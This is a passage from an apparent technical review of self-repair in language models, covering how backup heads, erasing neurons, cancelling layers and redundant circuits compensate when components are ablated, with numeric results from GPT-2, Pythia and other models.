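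In one experiment, researchers resample-ablated a head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so its total output hid these neurons' negative contributions. Because the researchers selected tokens with high repair, the experiment shows how the layer compensates but not how often.

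The researchers observed informally that a handful of neurons could often account for most of the final MLP layer's repair. They ablated one late head in each of four models, again on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of those tokens.

Such sums can mislead. If three neurons each restore 0.5 logits while thousands of others together remove 1.0, the net repair is 0.5, and any one of the three seems to explain all of it. Something similar happened in the final layer, where about 60% of the neurons hardly changed and the other 40% each shifted slightly. These small shifts were considerable in total but largely cancelled out. The strongest repairing neurons were usually erasers in the intact model, except in Llama-7B, where typically only the single strongest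 was.

The neurons that compensated also changed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which the Pythia-160M head had the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron appeared in the list for more than 16% of the tokens. They suspect a link to suppression neurons. Earlier work found that these neurons lower the probability of groups of related tokens. If different neurons suppress different tokens, a layer's total response could be regular, as it was at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, even though no particular neuron is reliably responsible for it.

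All of this concerns late layers, where a neuron's effect on the logits is easy to read. Erasure also seems to be common earlier in the network and without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, it was around −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had just written. The vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. The cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and MLP layers seemed to do most of it.

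The researchers then changed how much of a layer's output reached the next layer. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it made the next layer oppose it less. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's vector pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in early layers. The next layer was therefore supplying some of what was missing, whereas a layer that only erased would have just stopped opposing. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's output puts the network in states that never occur on real text, and that a separate mechanism may produce this partial replacement.

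GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no systematic cancelling between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 does show self-repair, so self-repair does not require this kind of cancelling.

### Compensation across model sizes

Gupta and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison of model sizes so far, but only on the name task. Their main comparison uses six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so they adjusted each ablation until the lost direct effect was about 0.8 logits. They then divided the network's response among the heads known to suppress copied words, all other heads, the MLP layers and the final normalisation. The table gives the results in logits. Positive values in the middle four columns offset the loss, and a negative value in the last column means the right name's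 lead grew.

| Model | Direct effect lost | Suppressing heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
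| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss and slightly more. In the three larger ones, between 54% and 68% of the loss reached the output. The smaller models also compensated in different ways. At 410 million parameters, most of the response was a release from suppression. At 1 billion and 1.4 billion, it came almost entirely from other heads, and at 1 billion a single head supplied at least 90% of those heads' positive response. A mechanism found in one model may therefore be nearly absent from a closely related model with the same architecture and training data.

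Large models differed from small ones partly because they had less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads lowered the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with about 0.2 at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and then correct it, whereas larger models build it up with less correction. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead did rise above its final value partway through the network. But this overshoot disappears if the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name in the sentence.

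Some heads still compensate in the larger models, even though the total response is small. In the 12B model, the researchers identified the 34 heads that produced most of the positive response and held them at their intact output so that they could not adjust. The damage rose by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the unablated heads had been only 0.07. Other components were presumably changing in ways that hurt the answer and offset most of the help. In the three largest models, when the suppressing heads were held in place as well, the damage exceeded the direct effect lost. The rest of the response was therefore adding to the damage, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

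Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but still running. In the 410M model, the researchers deliberately used a crude method to round the weights of ten name-copying heads to a 4-bit grid, and left all other weights alone. The ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the lead fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

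It is too early to conclude that compensation fades as models grow. The study used only one trained model at each size, and its error margins reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about a third. The two experiments differed in task, model family, amount removed and layers considered, any of which could matter as much as size.

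These studies measured self-repair directly in models with 125 million to 12 billion parameters. Work on larger models and other kinds of network has mostly removed whole layers and looked at the final result. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. In some cases, altering a layer made the prediction read out right after it much worse but left the final prediction nearly unchanged. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, the damage from altering early layers typically remained. Some recovery therefore occurs outside language models, but it is not clear that the same mechanisms produce it.

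### Why would a network compensate at all?

Networks don't lose layers in normal use, so the ability to compensate for a missing layer looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without offering evidence, that this ability helps during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, this "natural dropout" would favor networks that tolerate such failures, much as training with dropout does.

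A network can also develop tolerance to damage that was absent from its training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on intact number sequences and found that the models could still answer correctly when parts of a sequence were wrong or missing. Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

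Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. The normalisation result made them more cautious, because rescaling is a side effect of how the network computes its output. They now think many cases may be uninteresting consequences of pushing a model into states it doesn't normally reach. For the rest, they tentatively propose the iterative inference hypothesis.

According to this hypothesis, each layer receives a draft of the final answer and adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Many components do not form fixed chains in which each step prepares the next. In Rushing and Nanda's explanation of the backup name movers, described above, for example, the first capable head acts on a signal and clears it, and a later head acts only if the signal is still there. If so, self-repair does not require reserve components or a way to detect damage.

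Several findings fit this picture:

- Earlier research had shown that the correct token's logit usually builds up over many layers, and that models can stay fairly accurate without their final layer.
- The backup heads in GPT-2 small can copy names when they read the same residual stream as the name movers, as described above.
- Some heads respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda took what a head had written, added it to the stream that the same head reads, and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount they had added. They call such heads self-repressing and suggest that the output may carry a signal that the task is finished.

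The last finding is suggestive but ambiguous. Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, which contribute more after the same treatment, and heads that did both. A signal that the task is finished would not explain the self-reinforcing heads. A head could also repress itself because it erases whatever is already in the residual stream.

In a later experiment on the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues tested what the backup heads respond to. They deleted the name-copying heads' output from the backup heads' input only, so every other component still received it. The backups' contribution barely increased, or even fell slightly, whereas it had risen after a full ablation. That rise therefore depended on changes elsewhere in the network, not directly on the absence of the name-copying heads' output from the backups' own input. This is what one would expect if later heads respond to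 the state of the draft, but an ordinary chain of intermediate components would give the same result.

Newer evidence partly supports the iterative inference hypothesis. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the prediction for the current token considerably but hardly affected predictions for later tokens. This suggests that the second half refines the current answer, as the hypothesis says. However, these layers also had little effect on one another's computations. Iterative inference requires later layers to respond to what earlier ones left undone, and layers that work mostly independently would do little of that.

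There is also evidence against the hypothesis as a general account, some of it from Rushing and Nanda themselves. They report, as an anecdotal impression, that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. These heads let a model continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Perhaps the model has dedicated heads for this basic work because it needs it on every prompt. Another difficulty is that removing the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small destroyed most of the model's preference for the right name. These heads belong to a circuit with several dependent steps, and a task that takes several specialised steps may be too demanding for many layers to attempt in turn.

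The hypothesis can accommodate these exceptions if only some tasks are iterative, but it then predicts much less. It implies compensation wherever several heads in different layers can do the same job and respond to the same signal. To test this, researchers would have to establish which heads can do the job before removing any of them, then check whether the later ones compensate. Wang and colleagues worked in the reverse order with the name movers, discovering the backups by removing the heads that normally did the copying.

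## Do backup components switch on, or were they opposing the removed one all along?

With the weights frozen, every component computes a fixed function of its input, so an ablation cannot give it a new ability. Researchers disagree about the shape of that function. A backup component could stay inactive until most of the dominant circuit's output is gone. Or it could respond to every small change in that output, including the ordinary variation between sentences, in which case an ablation only produces an unusually large response.

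Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that an ablation activates, though they do not claim that the activation is sudden. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is a fixed dependence on the removed component that was already active in the intact network.

### Finding heads that matter only after a removal

Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much the size of their ablation effect grows once a chosen set of primary heads is gone. A head that was important all along ranks high only if its importance grows. Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in logits across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. This measure doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it is zero when ablation shifts all logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

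Their proof that intact-model scores can miss a dormant backup, described earlier, uses a small formula. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Let b be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The strength of the answer in the output is

strength = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the formula multiplies the backup's activation by zero, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. When q is 0, the answer depends entirely on b.

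To see how closely real backups resemble this one, the researchers zeroed the three name movers in GPT-2 small, using four samples of 96 sentences. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the right name's lead over the wrong one. Other parts of the model contributed the small remainder.

| | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
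| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Lead of the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled, rising by 1.11, and the lead fell by only 0.28. But the other 133 heads changed by 1.16, so the known backups account for only about half of the combined change. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, so weaker suppression probably explains much of their change.

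The researchers then removed the name movers again while freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the surviving behaviour depended on the backups' response to the removal. Freezing an eraser would also lower the lead, because the eraser would keep subtracting as it did in the intact network. When the researchers froze the eight heads whose direct contributions had risen most, a set that repeatedly included the negative head 10.7, the loss was 1.62. Freezing can therefore show that the heads' response matters, but not whether they took over the name movers' work or stopped opposing it.

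Joint ablation gives a clearer sign of redundancy. Removing the three name movers reduced performance by 0.28 and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, but removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. Ablating either group alone therefore misses much of its importance, because the other group is still intact. The conditional score captures this dependence.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the score finds the backups by ranking the 141 heads other than the name movers. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed in the intact model alone. Its eight top-ranked heads included four of the eight documented backups.

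Two controls support the result. The first removed other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because removing them did about as much damage as removing the name movers and changed the output by a similar amount. The AUC was then only about 0.40, so the backups do not react to just any damage of that size. The second held the normalisation factors fixed, which raised the AUC to 0.983 and rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

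This comparison may be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favors any score based on the same removal. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy names, but contribute little in the intact model. Five heads qualified, three of them documented backups and two of them new (11.1 and 11.6). Conditional co-ablation identified the five with an AUC of 0.983, while ordinary single-head ablation did slightly worse than guessing.

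The second list also shows that measurements of the intact model can help identify its backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name identified the documented backups with an AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers gave 0.93. The proof does not conflict with these results, because it covers only scores based on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. The backup heads are not fully dormant before ablation, since together they already contribute 0.57 to the lead.

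### Weaker evidence beyond the name movers

Only the name circuit has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues had to define repair differently for other circuits. They removed four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, each on three kinds of prompt. After each removal, they froze the remaining heads one at a time at their intact outputs and recorded the additional loss. They then checked, on separate prompts, whether heads with higher scores also caused larger losses when frozen.

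The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its average was only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was only 0.20 even for the name movers, and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. The score contains some information about which heads do the repair, but a head's rank only weakly predicts how much it repairs.

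A further test covered eight models from outside the GPT-2 family. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads, along with ten more heads chosen by the conditional score. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. This is weak evidence for recruitment, because removing a head that was important all along would also do damage. In three of the models, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the ten chosen by the score. In GPT-Neo, removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did 8.8 times as much damage as removing random ones, compared with 4.6 times for those chosen by conditional co-ablation.

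### A response that was there before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

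The researchers varied the core's signal instead of deleting it. On the dose scale introduced earlier, +1 is the core's activation on the statement, −1 is its activation on the twin, and 0 is the midpoint.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced that component's activation with its value on the twin, where the core received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. The core stayed at the chosen dose with and without this replacement, so its effect on the lead cancelled out. A negative contribution means the component had been lowering the lead. Later layers could respond to the replacement, so this is a total effect, unlike the direct contributions in the table above.

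Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

Here E is the component's contribution, λ is the dose, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. The constant, own, is the component's contribution at dose 0, where the core no longer favours either verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive. The table gives an invented example of each.

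| Dose | Counterweight: own = −0.2, γ = −0.6 | Relay: own = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Moving the core to dose 0 would almost stop the counterweight from opposing the correct verdict. Reversing the signal would make the counterweight begin to support that verdict. An experimenter might then conclude that a backup had switched on, even though the counterweight was still following the same rule. An ordinary zero ablation could give the same impression, since it can amount to a dose beyond −1, as in the earlier example.

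The researchers looked in the weights for candidates, meaning neurons and other units that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". They call these units directions because each one writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream. The core could influence 81 of them, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 had slopes that were close to zero or just short of significance.

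Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with an out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The typical error was about 9% of a direction's range.

One neuron in Gemma promotes the word "wrong". Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, was −2.1 in the intact model, about −0.4 (a fitted value) with the core's signal removed, and +1.1 with the signal reversed. The highlighted neurons in the other three models also had negative fitted contributions with the signal removed (dose 0). Removing the core's signal makes these neurons oppose the right verdict less, but only pushing the core towards the wrong verdict can make them support the right one.

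Conditional co-ablation would probably give the Gemma neuron a negative score, because the size of its effect shrinks when the core's signal is removed. The two papers therefore rely partly on different kinds of component. Gong and colleagues look for heads that become more important, while many of the components Ahmad and colleagues describe become less important as they stop opposing the answer.

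A "counterweight" can support the answer in the intact model, because the term refers only to the slope, meaning that the component's contribution to the answer rises as the core weakens. One direction in Mistral counts as a counterweight even though, according to its fitted line, it supported the correct verdict by about 0.2 at dose +1. Similarly, GPT-2's backup heads as a group already help the right name while the name movers are present, and help it more when the name movers' signal is weaker.

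### What the weights add

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the slopes reflect the network's wiring. For each direction, they compared the vector the core writes with the weights the direction uses to read the residual stream. Directions whose reading weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Calculating this alignment requires no prompts or ablation, so the slopes are unlikely to be merely a product of the intervention.

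But a component that switched on only after a large loss would also have to read the core's output, directly or indirectly. Alignment in the weights therefore shows that a connection exists, but not whether the direction opposed the core all along or switches on only after such a loss. Alignment also tracked the size of a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it tracked the slope.

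The main experiment also covers only one task, with the answer read at one position. The researchers chose directions with readable labels, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays can't be generalized to the whole network. They certify the law only for doses between −1 and +1, because most responses level off once the core's signal goes past full reversal. Zero ablation often falls outside that range.

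### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Results on ordinary text provide independent evidence that the opposition exists before ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found the cancellation between neighbouring layers described earlier in five of seven model families, and its strength was roughly proportional to the earlier layer's output.

They also used a linear approximation of a layer around its normal operating point to examine how it responds to very small changes in its input. For neighbouring layers that cancelled each other, they took the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's output was largest, which accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. The next layer's responses formed two clusters. In one, it removed about as much as the earlier layer had added, and in the other it strengthened the earlier layer's contribution by about half. Neighbouring layers without cancellation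 showed neither cluster, and their responses were mostly close to zero.

This approximation estimates the effect of small changes to the intact network. Such changes should reveal components that were opposing each other all along, but not backups that switch on only after a large loss, so the approximation tests the idea more directly than a full ablation does. The cancellation also seems to be learned. The language model OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5% of training, but one had begun to appear by 21%, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers.

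Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context. Cancellation was more common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning often depends on nearby words, and it increased later in a document. Both findings fit the proposal, but the researchers did not test it directly.

Cancellation between layers cannot explain the backups in GPT-2, which does not show it. Most of the counterweights on the verdict task are also a different phenomenon. For example, the Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong" is in layer 38, while the core neurons are in layers 28 and 33, and layers that far apart showed little systematic opposition. Still, all four model families in the verdict experiment are among the five with cancelling layers, so standing opposition might be unusually common in them. Results from GPT-2 therefore matter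 more to the dispute than its small size would suggest.

### What would a switch look like?

A gradual hand-off fits both accounts. Gong and colleagues reduced the output of all three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured the eight backups after each step. The last column of the table below shows how much the right name's lead falls, on average, when one backup is also ablated.

| Name-mover output removed | Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | Loss from ablating a backup |
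|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The first quarter of the removal produced about a quarter of the total rise in both measures. If the backups switched on only after a large loss, neither measure would have risen at that point. On average, the backups respond in proportion to the loss, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, although the measurements come from the paper that argues for recruitment.

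Even a perfectly dormant backup can respond in this way. In the formula from the blind-spot proof, suppose q falls gradually from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1. The backup then contributes 1 − q, which is zero in the intact model and rises linearly as the primary heads weaken. The backup is therefore dormant in the intact model but still coupled to the primary heads, since even the slightest weakening of them changes its contribution. Evidence for a switch would have to show that the backup's contribution stays flat near the intact state and then rises.

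The table's averages can hide such a stretch because they combine eight heads and hundreds of sentences. If each head switched on abruptly but at a different level of loss, or if the level varied between sentences, the average could still climb steadily. A rising ablation effect also does not prove that the head itself has responded. Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the name movers, but their ablation effect can still grow if later components make more use of what they write.

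Ahmad and colleagues fitted each direction separately, which avoids averaging across components, but their headline accuracy figures still do not exclude a threshold. Suppose a component's contribution is 0 between doses of +1 and 0, then rises steadily to 1 at a dose of −1. A straight line fitted to its values at +1, 0 and −1 has an intercept of 0.33 and a slope of −0.5. At doses of +0.5 and −0.5, the line predicts 0.08 and 0.58, while the true values are 0 and 0.5. The error is 8% of the component's range, and the out-of-sample R² is about 0.9. By both measures, a line would fit this component about as well as it fitted the real ones.

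The researchers acknowledge that the half doses cannot show that the relationship is a straight line rather than another smooth curve. Curves drawn through the three fitted points had about one sixth of the line's squared error at the half doses. The researchers report that adding a quadratic term hardly changed the slopes, but this would be expected even for the invented switch, because the doses lie symmetrically around zero and a symmetrical bend has little influence on the estimated slope.

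Another of their figures is evidence against a simple switch. Adding the quadratic term removed only 3% to 9% of the typical direction's misfit across all five doses, whereas it would remove more than 90% for the invented component. Most of these directions therefore probably don't have a threshold halfway through the range, at the same dose for true and false statements. Since each measurement averages hundreds of statement pairs, thresholds that vary from pair to pair remain possible.

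### The three heads that do not follow the line

The two accounts can be compared most directly in GPT-2's name circuit. Ahmad and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the two names swapped and shifted the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from their values in one sentence towards their values in the other. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven of them had reliable slopes and passed a linearity test, and all seven slopes were negative.

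Of the seven heads, 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, −0.89, and was already known to suppress copied words. Five others are heads that the paper lists as backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. One of these five, 11.6, was one of the two new heads on the second list that Gong and colleagues compiled, and was not among Wang and colleagues' eight backups. The seventh head, 10.0, is itself a name mover. On this measure, the strongest response is a loss of suppression, and most of the backups show a smaller dependence in the same direction.

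The test for linearity was lenient. A head passed if the quadratic term in its fit was no larger than the linear term, and the hypothetical switch above would also pass. The seven heads had quadratic terms at most 0.57 times their linear terms, but that still allows a response that is steep at one end of the range and nearly flat at the other.

Two of the three remaining heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded, with estimated slopes of −0.004 and −0.012, both within two standard errors of zero. Yet Gong and colleagues present 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled after they zeroed the name movers. Ablating name mover 10.0 cannot change 10.6's output, since both are in the same layer, so the discrepancy must come from some other difference between the experiments, such as the replacement values or the measure of a head's contribution.

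One possible explanation is that the dose scale changes only what distinguishes the two names. At dose 0, the name movers' output is halfway between the two names and keeps everything they have in common. A head that responds to any name being copied would not change with dose, but it could still react to zeroing the whole output. This would fit the earlier finding that most backups respond to something other than the "Mary" direction. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues' mean ablation also preserved some general information about names, and both heads still appeared on their list of backups.

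The flat responses may also depend on the procedure. In the GPT-2 experiment, the replacement value for each later head came from the partner sentence in the intact model. When the researchers instead took it from a partner sentence whose name movers were also dosed, as on the verdict task, all ten heads passed. The count also depends on the intact measurement. When the researchers left it out of the original fit, two of the late heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head before the name movers gained one.

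The third exception, 11.10, is the other negative name mover. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, so a straight line explained only 41% of the variation. The researchers traced the bend to 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the name movers' influence. As the name movers' signal weakens, 11.10 has less to suppress. But 10.7 also suppresses less, which leaves more for 11.10 to suppress. When the researchers moved 10.7's output along with the name movers' output, a straight line explained 97% of the variation.

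This makes 11.10 look more like a head with two competing influences than a switch. But the researchers added 10.7 to the intervention after the simple law had failed, so the improved fit explains the exception but doesn't count as a successful prediction. The exception also shows a limit of the law. If every link between the name movers and 11.10 were a straight line, their combination would be straight too, so at least one link must be curved. The paper describes 10.7's own response as strongly curved, even though 10.7 passed the test.

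Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out "genuine gating", in which a component has near-zero coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are the obvious places to look. An experimenter could weaken the name movers in small steps, starting close to the intact state, and record each head's response to each sentence. Some steps would have to reduce the part of the output that both names share, which the dose scale does not reduce. A response from the first step would indicate a standing coupling, while a flat response that later rose on the same sentence would indicate a switch.

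## How many circuits can do the same job, and can ablation count them?

If either of two circuits can produce an answer alone, removing only one changes nothing. An experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this, since removing all three lowered the right name's lead by only 5%. Removing components together can expose this redundancy, but the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of components. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, and some now claim that a great many circuits can support a single behaviour.

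### Why single removals miss redundancy

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which two components can feed a third. In an AND gate, the third component needs both inputs; in an OR gate, either input is enough; and in an ADDER gate, the third component adds them up. The paper illustrates these gates with a toy transformer that has two attention heads, A1 and A2, each writing a constant. Both heads write 1, except in the ADDER version, where A2 writes 1.5. An activation function then turns the sum x of the two constants into the output, which is max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and x for ADDER.

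| A1 | A2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| removed | present | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| present | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary ablation starts in the top row, with a working network, and corrupts one component. Researchers call this noising. They can also start in the bottom row, with everything corrupted, and restore one component, which they call denoising. The two procedures reveal different gates:

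| Gate | Corrupt A1, or A2 | Corrupt both | Joint effect minus sum of single effects | Restore A1, or A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| OR | 0, 0 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 |
| ADDER | 1, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5 |

Corrupting either input of the OR gate alone has no effect, because the other input is enough to produce the output. When both inputs are corrupted, restoring either one fully restores the output. With the AND gate, corrupting either input removes the output and restoring only one does not bring it back, so neither procedure alone finds every component that matters.

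This also explains why automated searches tend to return a single circuit. A widely used search called ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changes. At an OR gate, it discards the first connection it tries and keeps the second, because removing both would change the output. Which connection ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search. Researchers usually judge the result by its faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. A search for small, faithful circuits tends to drop the second route through an OR gate because it makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

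Chen, Yang and colleagues ran both procedures on GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection OR if it mattered only when restored, AND if it mattered only when corrupted, and ADDER if it mattered in both cases. As expected, removing one OR connection into a component had little effect on the output. This is weak confirmation, because a connection got the OR label partly by not mattering when corrupted.

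On the name task, the OR connections into a given component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding an S-inhibition head. AND connections mostly came from heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. Heads with the same role may therefore be able to replace each other even when nothing can replace all of them. This would fit the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw when they removed all four S-inhibition heads.

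The sorting is approximate. If one procedure keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections get the wrong label. The researchers had both procedures keep the same number of connections and assumed that this was the right balance.

### What joint ablation adds

The fourth column of the second table shows the interaction, the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups together, as described earlier, the interaction was 1.30 − (0.28 + 0.30) = 0.72, so more than half of the joint damage did not show up in the separate ablations.

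*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) extends this sum to any number of components. The joint effect equals the sum of the single effects, plus an interaction for every pair, every triple, and so on. Testing pairs is therefore not enough. If any one of three circuits suffices, removing one or two has no effect, and the whole loss appears only when all three are removed. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

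The same study tested which of the documented backup heads interact with the name movers. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, both in the intact model and after ablating the name movers.

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect with name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
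| 10.6 | – | – | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | – | – | +0.07 |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | – | – | at most 0.02 either way |

Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers in the intact model. On this test they are additive, meaning they contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are working. This is expected for 9.0, because it comes too early to respond to any of them. Ahmad and colleagues had also found almost no response in 10.1. The name "backup" fits 10.2 and 11.2 much better, although 11.2 hurts the answer in the intact model.

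A positive interaction can also reflect dependence between heads instead of redundancy. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, because 10.7's effect partly depends on 8.6.

Negative interactions are ambiguous too. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the earlier heads that supply its signals had negative interactions, as an AND gate would. However, the 26 heads of the name circuit and the other 118 heads in the model also interacted negatively as groups. Ablating the circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, so the interaction is about −2.5. In an AND gate, ablating the other heads after the circuit would have had no effect. Here it raised the lead by 1.08, because the other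 heads support the right name while the circuit works but push towards the wrong one when it does not.

An interaction therefore shows how much two groups depend on each other. An experimenter still has to look at the separate effects behind the interaction to find out whether one group replaces the other.

### Two subgraphs that share almost no connections

Researchers can also search for several subgraphs that each work alone, instead of removing circuits from a working network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small. The researchers looked for sheaves, their term for subgraphs that still perform a task when every other connection carries zero. The search favored small subgraphs that solve the task and whose removal leaves a network that fails at it. After finding one sheaf, the researchers ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its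 connections.

On the name task, this produced two sheaves, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 connections. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. The paper calls this overlap close to chance. It is very small, but roughly twice the 46 or so connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share.

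Further searches gave similar results. On eight other benchmark tasks, two sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every sheaf reached at least 91% accuracy. Twenty sheaves for the name task had only 11 connections in common, although they averaged more than 900 each.

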